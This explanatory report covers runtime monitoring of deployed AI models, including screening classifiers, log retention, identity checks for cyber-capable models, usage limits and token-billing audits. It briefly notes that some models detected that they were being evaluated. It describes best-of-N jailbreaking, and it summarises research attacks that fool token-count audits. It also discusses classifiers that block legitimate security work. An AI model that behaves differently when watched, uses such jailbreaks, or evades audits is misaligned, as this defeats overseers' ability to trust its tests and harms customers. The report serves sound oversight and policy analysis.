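# Runtime monitoring of deployed AI models and its effects on user privacy and developer control

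## What runtime monitoring is and whom it affects

Runtime monitoring is the supervision of an AI model while it serves real requests, mostly by software and partly by people. Providers (the companies that train and serve models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) check who is sending requests, measure how much each customer uses, screen inputs and outputs, keep records, read a few of them, and sometimes cut off a customer's access. They do this in addition to testing models before release.

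"Monitoring" often has a wider sense. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US standards agency NIST, applies the word to any measurement of a system in operation, including whether its infrastructure runs reliably and whether the system still works as intended. Supervising how people use a model is one part of that field, and it raises the hardest privacy questions because a person or program has to look at what people wrote.

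### One request, from login to review

Suppose a medical clinic buys a tool that summarises letters. The small software company that built the tool on a provider's model is the developer, and the receptionist who uses it is the end user. She pastes in a specialist's letter about a patient and asks for a summary. The developer's software adds its own instructions and sends the whole text through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a model and receive answers.

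The request carries a secret key, which the provider's servers use to identify the customer and the models that customer may use. This check is a formality for most models, but it restricts access to a few. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, for example, approval for specialist security work covers only a particular organisation, project, model and product, and knowing the model's name is not enough to gain access. A meter then counts tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write and that providers bill for. Counting them does not require interpreting what the request says.

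Screening uses a separate model, called a classifier, to score the prompt for signs of a forbidden use. A request for a letter about a hip replacement should score close to zero, while a request for one about a patient infected with a dangerous pathogen might score higher. If the score exceeds a threshold, the prompt is flagged as suspected misuse. A flag on a legitimate request, such as the letter about the infected patient, is a false positive. OpenAI introduced checks of this kind with its GPT-5 model, and an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach the high-risk levels gets an error and a warning by email.

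While the model generates the summary, the provider may also run a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations instead of its text. Another check covers the answer, which normally appears on the screen a few words at a time. When OpenAI suspects an end user of breaking its rules, however, it may hold back the whole answer until further checks finish. If the answer fails them, the receptionist sees none of it.

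By default, OpenAI then records API use in an abuse monitoring log, which it keeps for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI needs the log to protect its services or other people from harm. The log may hold the prompt, the answer and the classifier's results. OpenAI can therefore keep a copy of the patient's letter for a month, even though the patient has never dealt with the company.

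Software can later search such logs for patterns that no single request would show, and people may review them too. At Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Foundry cloud service, reviewers may open only exchanges that the system has flagged or that belong to a potentially abusive pattern. They look up each record by its request number, from a secured workstation, with a manager's approval. As a last step, the provider can act against the account. OpenAI, for example, ends a whole organisation's access to GPT-5 if high-risk requests to that model continue past a set period, usually seven days.

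OpenAI expects its cybersecurity checks to affect only a small portion of traffic, but it runs the checks itself and has not published a count to support that forecast. It also acknowledges that the checks will sometimes flag legitimate defensive work.

### Who can see what

A provider that sells directly to the developer receives the letter, the summary and the developer's account details. It does not receive the receptionist's name unless someone sends it, and it knows little about what the clinic does with the summary. To narrow this gap, OpenAI recommends that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by hashing a username or email address (scrambling it with a one-way formula). Hashing only partly achieves OpenAI's stated aim of not passing on identifying information, because anyone who already has a list of email addresses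 can hash each one the same way and look for a match, unless the developer has mixed a secret into the formula. The code also links all of one person's requests, as it is designed to do.

Many businesses buy models from cloud resellers such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft, which run other companies' models on their own machines. The model's maker may then be unable to see what customers send. AWS runs models in accounts that their makers cannot enter, and Microsoft states that OpenAI does not receive Microsoft customers' prompts. But the terms differ by model, and they change. In June 2026, InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* reported that AWS customers who wanted Anthropic's new model had to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic. By November, AWS's *Data retention* described another arrangement, in which AWS keeps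 the content and its staff may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it.

Google Cloud tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use the same model, but Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the retained data stays inside Google's cloud. Google also mentions investigative tools that model providers deploy on logged data, so perhaps Anthropic's software inspects the records without moving them out of Google's cloud. That would reconcile the two accounts, but buyers may want to confirm it.

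The developer sees everything that passes through its own product and can keep its own logs, but it sees much less of the provider's reasoning. A safety alert from OpenAI gives the request number, the model, a type of error and whether the system recorded the request as blocked. For customers whose content OpenAI does not keep, the field for the reason is empty. When a company buys a ready-made chat product for its staff, the employer may also be able to read their conversations. OpenAI lets enterprise customers export conversation logs from their workspace, so a manager may read conversations that no one at OpenAI has opened.

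The receptionist sees a summary, a delay or an error, but the patient sees nothing and has no account through which to object. People like the patient, whose details appear in someone else's prompt, also make investigations harder. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot lawfully share without consent. They also cite research finding that every party in the chain has only partial information. For example, a provider may hold a suspicious prompt without knowing the developer's business, while the developer never learns what looked suspicious.

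### Why testing before release is not enough

Monitoring can expose patients' letters, but Rao and colleagues give several reasons why thorough testing cannot replace it. Testers work in controlled settings and cannot reproduce the variety of real use. The same prompt can produce different answers on different occasions, so passing a test once does not guarantee passing it again. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. The report, which draws on 87 papers and three workshops, is a sound guide to what practitioners worry about, but it does not measure how much harm monitoring prevents.

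Anthropic makes a different argument, which concerns users more than models. Testers can examine a model's answers, but they can't observe customers who haven't signed up yet, and some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. Anthropic's example is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will get through. Each variation may look like a clumsy question, and the attack is recognizable only from the series. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds the example of stolen credentials. A thief using a stolen key looks like a paying customer, and the best clue is traffic that differs from that customer's usual activity.

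This is a good argument for keeping records for some time, but it does not settle how long or show that the provider must hold them. Anthropic has accepted in practice that the provider need not hold them, since its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards let customers store the monitoring records in their own cloud accounts. *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), from the industry's own Frontier Model Forum, calls logs valuable and cost-effective for finding what real-time checks miss, but also warns of significant privacy concerns for users who may not want their conversations retained.

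### What providers collect, and for what purpose

Providers monitor models to prevent harm, but also to charge for use and limit access, which require much less information. Billing requires an account and a token count, and a permission check requires an identity and a list of what that identity may do. Only preventing harm requires software or a person to read the prompts, so a customer can object to stored prompts without objecting to billing or access checks.

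In practice, providers do not always keep these purposes separate. AWS makes consent to safety review a condition of access. If a customer's settings forbid retention, Claude Fable 5 is marked as unavailable and the customer's requests to it fail. OpenAI decides access and logging independently, so a customer approved for its cybersecurity program must still apply separately to have its prompts left out of the logs.

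Monitoring involves three kinds of data. Content is the prompt, the answer and any files. Metadata is information about the exchange, such as the time, the account, the model and the number of tokens. Signals are what software derives from content, such as a risk score, a flag or a category like "cyber". OpenAI counts classifier results as metadata, but this report treats them separately because a signal reveals something about what a person wrote even after the text has been deleted.

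Signals derived from a conversation can also be kept longer and shared more widely than its text. When Anthropic's systems flag a consumer's chat as a violation, Anthropic may keep the chat for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. In April 2026, under an earlier version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stored no prompts or answers but could share anonymised classifier metrics with the companies whose models it ran. A promise about "your data" may well cover only content, not metadata. For example, a customer can have OpenAI store content in a chosen region, but the guarantee does not extend to account details, usage statistics or billing records.

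### Kept, read, or used for training

Customers tend to ask whether a provider "uses" their data, which could mean that the company keeps the content, lets its staff read it, or trains models on it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) addresses these separately. Zero data retention (ZDR) is an agreement that the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and answers once it has processed a request. Under it, OpenAI also promises that its staff cannot review the content and that it does not train on enterprise data unless the customer opts in.

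The answers vary independently, as these arrangements for business customers show.

| Arrangement | Does the company keep content? | Can its staff read it? | Does it train on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | Up to 30 days, with exceptions | Yes, in safety review | Only if the customer opts in |
| OpenAI API with ZDR | No, with exceptions | No, with one exception | Only if the customer opts in |
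| OpenAI "Private Retention" | Yes, encrypted on servers OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it, with one exception | Only if the customer opts in |
| Microsoft Foundry, default | A sample, after signs of abuse | Yes, flagged material | Only with permission |
| Google Cloud, for Anthropic and OpenAI models it labels "Advanced AI" | All of it, up to 30 days | Yes, flagged prompts | No |

The exception on staff access is that if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material in an image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, whatever the customer has agreed to. Some API features also have to store data to work, even for a customer with ZDR.

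None of these arrangements turns off automated screening. Microsoft can exempt approved customers from storage and human review, but automated systems may still examine their prompts as they arrive, and Microsoft may restrict an account based on what they find. Anthropic also applies its real-time classifiers to customers with ZDR, so a hospital cannot use ZDR to prevent automated checks of its text for misuse.

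Anthropic's terms differ for consumers and businesses. Anthropic states that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. Its consumer privacy policy, in the text archived by ConductAtlas, lets people opt out of training, except for conversations flagged for safety review. Anthropic may still use those to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its policies or conduct safety research. Besides interrupting a chat, a false positive can therefore lengthen the time Anthropic keeps the conversation and override the user's choice about training.

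### Two kinds of control

"Control" has two meanings in disputes about monitoring, and the people who use the word do not always notice.

A provider keeps control over its model after release as long as requests run through servers that it or its reseller operates. It can add a classifier, tighten a threshold or withdraw a customer's access. It gives up most of this control if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy. Anthropic has worked to keep its control across resellers. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the extra rules for its most capable models, including retention for at least 30 days by default, "follow the model" onto every cloud that offers it.

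The other is the developer's control over its product: whom it serves, how quickly the product responds, where its customers' data goes, and what it can tell a user whose request has failed. Monitoring limits all of these. The company that sells the letter tool may get answers late because of a check it cannot inspect. If OpenAI concludes with high confidence that the receptionist broke its rules, it blocks her identifier, and it says it cannot currently unblock individual identifiers. The developer is also responsible for people it may barely know. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* holds customers responsible for whatever their end users enter, and AWS may suspend a customer that does not reply to its questions.

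More control for the provider does not always mean less for the developer. A developer whose key has been stolen benefits if the provider notices. Safety identifiers can also protect the developer's business. Under OpenAI's cybersecurity rules, suspicious activity by one user can lead to the whole organisation losing access if the developer sends no identifiers. If it does send them, OpenAI can suspend only that user. In exchange, OpenAI gets a record that links each end user's requests together. The developer decides whether to accept this exchange, even though the record is about its end users.

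## Deciding who may use which model

Anyone who opens an account can use most AI models, but providers set stricter requirements for customers who want a model that could do serious harm. OpenAI may require an organisation to prove its identity before using certain models or features. For the most sensitive models, providers review each customer's application individually. Customers tell the provider more about themselves at each step, and in return the model usually refuses fewer of their requests.

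### Fable and Mythos

Anthropic sells Claude Fable 5 to everyone and reserves Claude Mythos 5 for approved customers. When it launched them in June 2026, it described Mythos 5 as the same model as Fable 5 with the safeguards lifted in some areas. If a Fable 5 user asks for certain kinds of help with hacking, biology or chemistry, Anthropic's system passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that lacks the reasoning ability to complete it, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). The system also reroutes requests that look like distillation, the use of one model's answers to train another.

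Approval exempts a customer from certain blocks, and how much that helps depends on the customer's job. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but that average includes people who never ask about security. According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the safeguards on its general models "block most cyber work". A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, can therefore expect far more interruptions than average.

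Anthropic has widened access to Mythos in stages. In April 2026, it gave a preview to a small group of organisations that secure critical software, under the name Project Glasswing. The group got Mythos 5 in June, and TechSpot reported that select biology researchers would get it too. By August, customers could also use it in Anthropic's Claude Security product, according to the company's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). In October, Anthropic let verified security professionals apply for Mythos directly. In November, its *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden vulnerabilities* (2026) announced Mythos 5.2 for government teams on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work. Anthropic still lists Mythos as open only to approved partners, but an individual bug hunter with a paid account can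 now qualify.

### What each check collects

The lightest check is requiring an account. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* lists a name, contact details, date of birth and payment information among the data the company collects from consumers, and an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* also lists a phone number. These details don't prove who someone is, but requiring a card and a phone number makes it more expensive to open hundreds of accounts. OpenAI sets no fixed period for keeping these details. If a user deletes their account, it removes their personal data within 30 days, except for data it needs to keep longer, such as payment records. OpenAI also screens people who have not shown identity documents. Biometric Update reported that Persona, an identity-verification company, checks OpenAI's new sign-ups against international sanctions lists.

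For a full identity check, Anthropic and OpenAI both require a physical government-issued document and may ask for a selfie. Anthropic's consumer policy, quoted in Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback*, lets it collect an image of the document and details such as the ID number. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, Persona holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for instance to review an appeal. Anthropic decides how long Persona keeps them, but its explanation to users doesn't give a period, and OpenAI doesn't give one for its identity checks either. One developer's forum post, *OpenAI - We need to talk about org verification*, quotes consent wording in which Persona promises to destroy face-scan data when the check is complete or within three years of the person's last contact with Persona,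 as its client instructs. The developer suspected that Persona keeps the documents for longer.

An organisation must supply its legal name, address and, if asked, a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* states that the company may compare these with official records and run a risk screening, but does not specify who stores the documents or for how long. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, and trying to verify more may lead to a block. This rule makes it harder for a banned user to return, but it could also block a freelancer who manages accounts for several clients.

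To limit access by location, a provider can start with the IP address, which shows roughly where a device is. OpenAI logs this address and sets no fixed period for keeping it. A VPN can disguise an IP address but not the country that issued a passport, and OpenAI accepts identity documents only from countries it supports. OpenAI also does not offer its security programme in every region.

OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* describes a system that estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use ChatGPT. Adults it mistakes for minors get a version with teen protections, which they can leave by sending Persona a selfie or an ID. Persona deletes these within seven days. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from such adults, and also that OpenAI had said Persona returns only a yes or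 no. OpenAI now states that it receives a date of birth or an age prediction, which is more than it needs to tell adults from children.

Anthropic does not allow under-18s to use its consumer product. If it concludes that a user is a minor, it disables the account, and the user can prove they are an adult through Yoti, another verification company. Anthropic's *Age assurance on Claude* says that Yoti deletes the selfie or document as soon as it has checked the user's age, and that Anthropic learns only whether the user passed.

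### What security professionals can unlock

Anthropic and OpenAI both run programmes for people who defend computer systems. The current terms are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and in the help pages for OpenAI's Daybreak, formerly called Trusted Access for Cyber. Customers apply for a tier, which determines how much the models will help them work with exploits (code that takes advantage of a vulnerability).

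| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis and confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
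| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on newer models, plus GPT-5.6 Cyber; GPT-6 Cyber needs separate approval |

Anthropic gives individuals more access than OpenAI does. All of Anthropic's tiers include Mythos, whereas OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for anyone who has only Blue approval.

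Applicants accept closer monitoring in return for access. Anthropic retains data from everyone in the programme except exempt organisations, and by default requires human review of automated flags. Amazon Bedrock, the AWS service that offers Claude, does not yet support such review, so only exempt organisations can use the programme there. At OpenAI, a project with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing, an automated scan of stored content, before it can use GPT-6 Cyber.

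Organisations also take on legal risk. OpenAI's participant addendum, published under the programme's earlier name, requires customers to report any material change to their applications and lets OpenAI suspend access at its sole discretion without a refund. Most customers must also cover third parties' claims, with no cap on liability, if their approved credentials are used in breach of the rules, so a leaked key could be very expensive.

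Developers also cannot freely pass their access on to customers. Anthropic approves each outside service separately and does not yet accept applications for products in which customers can prompt the model themselves. OpenAI restricts Daybreak to internal use and refers developers with outside customers to a partner programme.

Anthropic's programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards, so biologists cannot use it to get past biology blocks. A virologist whose legitimate question triggers a biology classifier would need a separate arrangement, like the one TechSpot reported for select researchers.

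### A researcher tests her own software

Suppose an independent researcher has written a small mail server and suspects that a malformed message could let an attacker take it over. She asks Claude Opus 5.5 to confirm this, and the answer stops halfway. Sebastian van de Meer (2026) describes the same experience in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, a post on his German security blog. A classifier labelled his session "cyber", and the weaker Opus 4.8 took over. He adds that the classifiers also examine files, search results and saved memory, so her source code could trigger the block even if her question sounds harmless.

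Someone who wants a model to review code and patch known issues may not need approval, since Anthropic's general models can do both. If they want the model to check whether an exploit works, they can apply for Defense Access as an individual. They need a paid plan, and on the Pro plan they have to buy usage credits to use Mythos. In Anthropic's Verification Portal, they photograph their passport, take a selfie if asked, describe their work and accept the terms. They can't edit or withdraw the application after sending it. Anthropic aims to answer within two days, and an applicant who is turned down can reapply after seven days.

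Once Anthropic approves a security researcher, her access turns on automatically. She may test her own software and hunt for bugs independently, but she needs further approval to do security work for a client. She gives up her anonymity, and the company keeps her prompts, which a reviewer may read if Anthropic's systems flag them. This exposure is unusual because her prompts may describe a vulnerability she has not yet fixed.

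Defense Access would let her confirm a vulnerability, but developing an exploit requires Red Team Access, which Anthropic gives only to organisations. If she sets up a testing company, it can use a recent CVE credit, a public acknowledgement for finding a catalogued vulnerability, as evidence, but the credit must be in the company's name. Without that or a comparable accreditation, a small firm must have been registered for at least a year and have two certified testers, so she would not qualify while working alone.

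At OpenAI she would apply for Daybreak Blue. She must be at least 18, have a paid plan and own a physical security key. A passkey stored on her phone does not count. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explained that members without such a key return to standard access. If OpenAI finds her ineligible, its support staff cannot override or explain the decision.

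Some legitimate researchers seem unable to get or keep access. In the forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports that OpenAI's programme refused them even though they had passed Persona's check. Anthropic had approved the same researcher at once. Users in another thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), lost access they already had. OpenAI admitted fault and invited them to reapply, but at least one then failed the new check. These complaints do not show how common the problem is, but a researcher who depends on the tool should have an alternative ready.

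### Whether identity checks are worth it

Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* points out that Anthropic introduced its identity checks amid growing abuse by cybercriminals. An attacker may give up when asked for a passport, and one who shows it is easier to trace. The checks also help experts. Without them, a provider has to treat a defender and a criminal the same way when they type the same sentence, which in practice means blocking both.

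It is less clear how much misuse the checks prevent. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says they will not stop all of it but, combined with other safeguards, "meaningfully reduce the risk of harm". It does not quantify the reduction. The claim is plausible, but someone other than the person whose passport was checked may be using the account today, which is a good reason for the companies' login rules. OpenAI wants individuals to use hardware keys, and Anthropic requires customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer allow static or long-lived keys for Defense Access.

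The most obvious drawback of identity checks is the loss of anonymity. A researcher who studies her own government's spyware may have good reason not to link her passport to her prompts. Identity checks also create a risk of breaches. Keeping the images off Anthropic's systems reduces the number of copies, but Persona works for both companies, which makes it a more attractive target. A breach of face images is especially serious because people can't change their faces as they would a stolen password.

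The rules also exclude people who have done nothing wrong, including those in unsupported regions and those without an accepted document. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support around the world. The money should help defenders who cannot afford the tools, but it will not help those in countries OpenAI does not support.

The checks seem reasonable for people who want help writing exploits, since the danger is real and they get a more useful model in exchange. They are harder to justify for an ordinary adult who is asked for a selfie because software misjudged her age, since she only regains the service she already had.

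### Proving eligibility without revealing identity

A digital credential can prove one fact about a person without revealing the rest. A trusted organisation checks the person's documents once and issues a digitally signed statement, such as "over 18". Other companies can then verify the signature without seeing the documents. Anthropic already accepts this kind of credential for age checks, letting users share a verified "over 18" attribute from Yoti's Digital ID app. Yoti knows the user's identity, but Anthropic does not learn it from the check.

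Age checks suit this method because the provider needs only a yes or no. Access for security testers is harder. A certification body could vouch that someone is a qualified tester, but the provider also wants to stop banned users from returning with new credentials. Some cryptographic designs solve this by giving each person a single fixed pseudonym for each provider, which the provider can ban without learning the person's name. But police could trace a user after a crime only if some party could link the pseudonym to that person, and the user's anonymity would then depend on that party.

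Other information could still identify her. She probably pays by card, and her stored prompts may contain her name or code she has published. A professional red team must also confirm that someone with authority over the systems has approved each test, which is hard without naming the systems' owner.

Credentials could still let companies collect fewer images of passports and faces. For now, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuse mobile driving licences and other digital IDs in their identity checks, although digital documents are best suited to disclosing one fact at a time.

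## Counting usage and checking the bill

After approving a customer, a provider meters the customer's usage. The count determines the bill and when the provider slows or stops service. The customer has to rely on the provider's figures, and with models that reason before they answer, most of the bill can be for text that nobody outside the provider sees.

### How the meter works

The provider counts the tokens it receives and the tokens the model generates, and multiplies each total by a price. Output usually costs more than input. A developer can cache text that it sends repeatedly, such as the letter tool's standing instructions, and Anthropic then charges a fraction of the normal input price to read it again.

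Anthropic does not charge for failed requests, according to *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, but it does charge for a request that was on track to succeed when the customer's software disconnected. A developer whose program stops waiting too early can therefore pay for answers the program never receives. Most organisations buy credits in advance and lose access when the credits run out, unless they have turned on automatic top-ups.

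### Rate limits, spending caps and quotas

According to Anthropic's *Rate limits*, the company limits API customers' usage to reduce misuse and manage capacity. For each class of model, it caps the requests, input tokens and output tokens a customer may use per minute. The allowance refills continuously, so a limit of 60 requests per minute may mean one per second in practice, and a short burst can fail even if the customer has been idle for most of the minute. Input read from the cache does not count toward the limit, so a customer that has a limit of 2 million input tokens per minute and reads 80% of its input from the cache can process 10 million.

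Anthropic also caps monthly spending, and it raises both kinds of limit as a customer moves up through its tiers.

| Tier | Monthly spending cap | Input tokens per minute, Fable 5 models | Input tokens per minute, Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 500,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Build | $1,000 | 1,500,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 4,000,000 | 10,000,000 |

Anthropic assigns the tier automatically from a customer's usage history and account standing, and it may start new customers on lower limits to prevent fraud. A customer that reaches its spending cap cannot use the API until the first of the next month unless Anthropic raises the cap. If the letter tool became popular in its second month, it could reach the cap and stop working for every clinic. Buying through a cloud company does not always avoid these limits, since AWS's *Rate limits and quotas* states that Anthropic manages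 the limits for Claude Platform on AWS.

Subscribers pay a flat monthly price for a usage quota. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, most paid plans have one limit that resets every five hours and another that resets weekly, and the two most expensive individual plans have a separate weekly limit for Fable. A subscriber who runs out can wait or buy usage credits at API prices. EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026) reported that in October Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its $200 plan.

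Quotas are hard to plan around because the provider can change them. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was permanently raising weekly limits in Claude Code, its programming tool, by 25%. This replaced a temporary 50% increase, so subscribers' existing limits would fall by 17%. Anthropic said so in the same notice, but the software developer Manton Reece (2026) had to read it several times to realise it was bad news. Some subscribers have sued Anthropic over how it marketed the usage in its top plans. Anthropic has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it "never promised" fixed rates, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*.

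### What the usage record reveals

Providers still keep a record of usage under zero data retention because they have to bill the customer. Anthropic's console charts a customer's token use by hour and by model, and shows the share of input that came from the cache. It can also show usage separately for each workspace, which is a subdivision of the customer's account. Anthropic needs at least this much data to produce the charts.

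Suppose the developer of the letter tool sets up a workspace for each clinic. Without keeping any letters, the provider could tell from its usage records when each clinic opens, when it closes for holidays and roughly how much correspondence it handles. A sudden rise in one town might suggest an outbreak. The provider could also see whether the tool was gaining customers, which the developer may not want to reveal to a provider that sells its own products. The same records can also help the provider notice a stolen key.

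### Paying for hidden reasoning

Many models work through a problem in text before they answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that API users cannot see these reasoning tokens but pay for them as output. Google also charges for its models' thinking.

Take a request with 2,000 input tokens, an answer of 500 tokens and 8,000 tokens of hidden reasoning. The prices below are illustrative.

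| Part of the request | Tokens | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2,000 | $5 | $0.0100 |
| Visible answer | 500 | $25 | $0.0125 |
| Hidden reasoning | 8,000 | $25 | $0.2000 |
| Total | 10,500 | | $0.2225 |

Hidden reasoning makes up about 90% of this bill, or twenty cents. The customer can check the other charges, a little over two cents, but has to trust the provider's count of hidden tokens. If the meter recorded 10,000 extra hidden tokens by mistake, the bill would rise by 22% and the answer would look the same.

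*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons for providers to hide their models' reasoning: competitors could train their own models on it, attackers could use it to get around safety measures, and it may contain private information. Hiding the reasoning therefore protects some users, but it also prevents customers from checking what they pay for.

Bills can also be wrong by accident. In 2026, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code team, posting on Hacker News as trq_, promised full refunds and extra credits to everyone affected by a billing bug. He admitted that the company's support process wasn't set up to pass such a complex problem to engineers. Another user in the thread complained about an unexplained invoice for $45.08.

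### Can an outsider check the count?

Even when the text is visible, the same text can have different token counts. A model might produce "letter" as a single token or as "let" and "ter", and the customer sees the same word either way. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging by the token gives providers an incentive to report the version with more tokens. If a provider had to disclose its model's next-token probabilities, finding the longest plausible version would be computationally impractical, but the paper presents a shortcut that finds longer versions cheaply enough to make a profit.

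Researchers have tried to verify the number of hidden reasoning tokens without revealing the text. In *CoIn* (2025), the provider converts the tokens into numerical fingerprints and commits to them in a hash tree, which makes later changes detectable. An auditor checks a small sample to confirm the count. A small neural network then scores whether the sampled reasoning is relevant to the answer, to catch providers that pad the count with irrelevant tokens.

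Hoque and colleagues defeated this check by inserting copies of the model's genuine reasoning. The hash tree proves that the provider has not changed its submission, but not that the model generated the text while answering. Random repeats raised the count by about 550% on average, and the audit still passed. Rejecting exact duplicates barely helped, because adding a few stray tokens to each copy made it look new. Repeating the whole reasoning text inflated the count the most, by 1,469%, which would turn a correct $100 bill for reasoning into about $1,569.

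PALACE, the method in *Predictive Auditing*, estimates how much reasoning a question needed from the prompt and the answer, and flags bills that differ too much from the estimate. Hoque and colleagues raised PALACE's estimate by an average of 82 tokens by adding the word "boxed" to the end of answers. Rewriting answers at greater length raised it by 30%. When the provider also supplied the auditor's training data, they achieved inflation of 247%. They also evaded a statistical test designed for reasoning the user can read by over-reporting some requests and under-reporting others, for a net gain of 51%.

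These laboratory attacks on research tools are not evidence that any large provider overcharges, but they show that an audit is weak if the provider supplies all the evidence. Hoque and colleagues recommend having a third party rerun requests, or using cryptographic proofs or secure hardware to show what the model computed. Each option requires the provider's cooperation or access to its model.

When an AI agent makes many calls through a broker, a bill may count one call twice or charge it to the wrong task. Du, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, solve this smaller problem by matching each charge to a receipt signed by the provider, which adds 54 to 66 milliseconds of processing per request. This would help a developer who has to divide costs between customers. But a provider can sign an inflated count, so the receipts do not prove how many hidden tokens the model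 used.

### Padded answers

A provider could also report every token honestly but make the model produce more of them. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, tested five ways of doing this, including a hidden instruction to elaborate, on four open-weight models. Each made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about two percentage points.

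Their test for padding relies on padded answers being hard to lengthen much further. The customer sends each of 20 questions twice, once normally and once with a request for more detail. If the second answer is hardly longer than the first, the service may already be padding. The test raised an alarm 85% of the time, averaged over services that padded anywhere from none to all of their answers. The false alarm rate averaged under 2%, but it reached 7% for one model when its instructions included "You are a helpful assistant."

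Chen and colleagues then tested 15 third-party services that sell access to OpenAI's GPT models. The test flagged seven of the eleven services selling newer models, but none of the four selling the older GPT-4o mini. The researchers point out that this does not prove deliberate padding. Newer models may respond less to a request for more detail, especially as the test had been calibrated on different models. Running it on OpenAI's own API would help to show whether the resellers are responsible.

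### Is it the model the customer ordered?

A seller can also save money by quietly serving a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) analyses several ways to hide this. The seller might run a quantized copy, which is cheaper to run because it stores the model's numbers less precisely, or substitute another model for only a random share of requests. It might also recognise common test questions and use the real model for those.

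The usual way to detect substitution is to compare a service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) builds a fingerprint of each model from such a copy and checks whether a reseller's answers match it. The paper also tries to identify the substitute and estimate the share of requests the reseller diverts. Its benchmark covers 16 models from ten families. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) proposes a test, which needs no trusted copy, for cases where the customer pays for more reasoning effort than the model applies.

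Chen and colleagues cite audits that found silent model substitution, and bills off by as much as 62.8%, at commercial gateways, which resell many models through one interface. But a mismatch doesn't always mean deception. When Chen and colleagues ran an older comparison test on an honest service running Ministral-3-14B, adding the same "helpful assistant" instruction caused false alarms in 97% of trials. A provider may also switch models openly for safety reasons, as Anthropic does with Fable.

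A customer who suspects a reseller can buy the same model from its maker and compare the two. If the customer suspects the maker of a closed model, there is no independent copy to compare against, so they can only look for changes over time.

### Running subscriptions through other companies' tools

The most disputed usage limits of 2026 concerned which software subscribers could use. Many people had connected their Claude subscriptions to OpenClaw, an open-source tool that runs a model as an agent, working through tasks with little supervision. On 4 April, Anthropic stopped covering this use under their plans and began charging for it separately at metered rates.

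In an email to customers, quoted in the Hacker News thread *Anthropic to limit Using third-party harnesses with Claude subscriptions*, Anthropic said that third-party harnesses put "an outsized strain on our systems" and that it needed to prioritise customers using its core products. Axios' *The AI agent buffet is closed* (2026) described a wider conflict between users who want agents running constantly and companies trying to control costs and capacity. The Next Web (2026) reported that some users faced costs up to 50 times higher, and that OpenClaw's creator, who had since joined OpenAI, called Anthropic's decision a betrayal of open-source developers.

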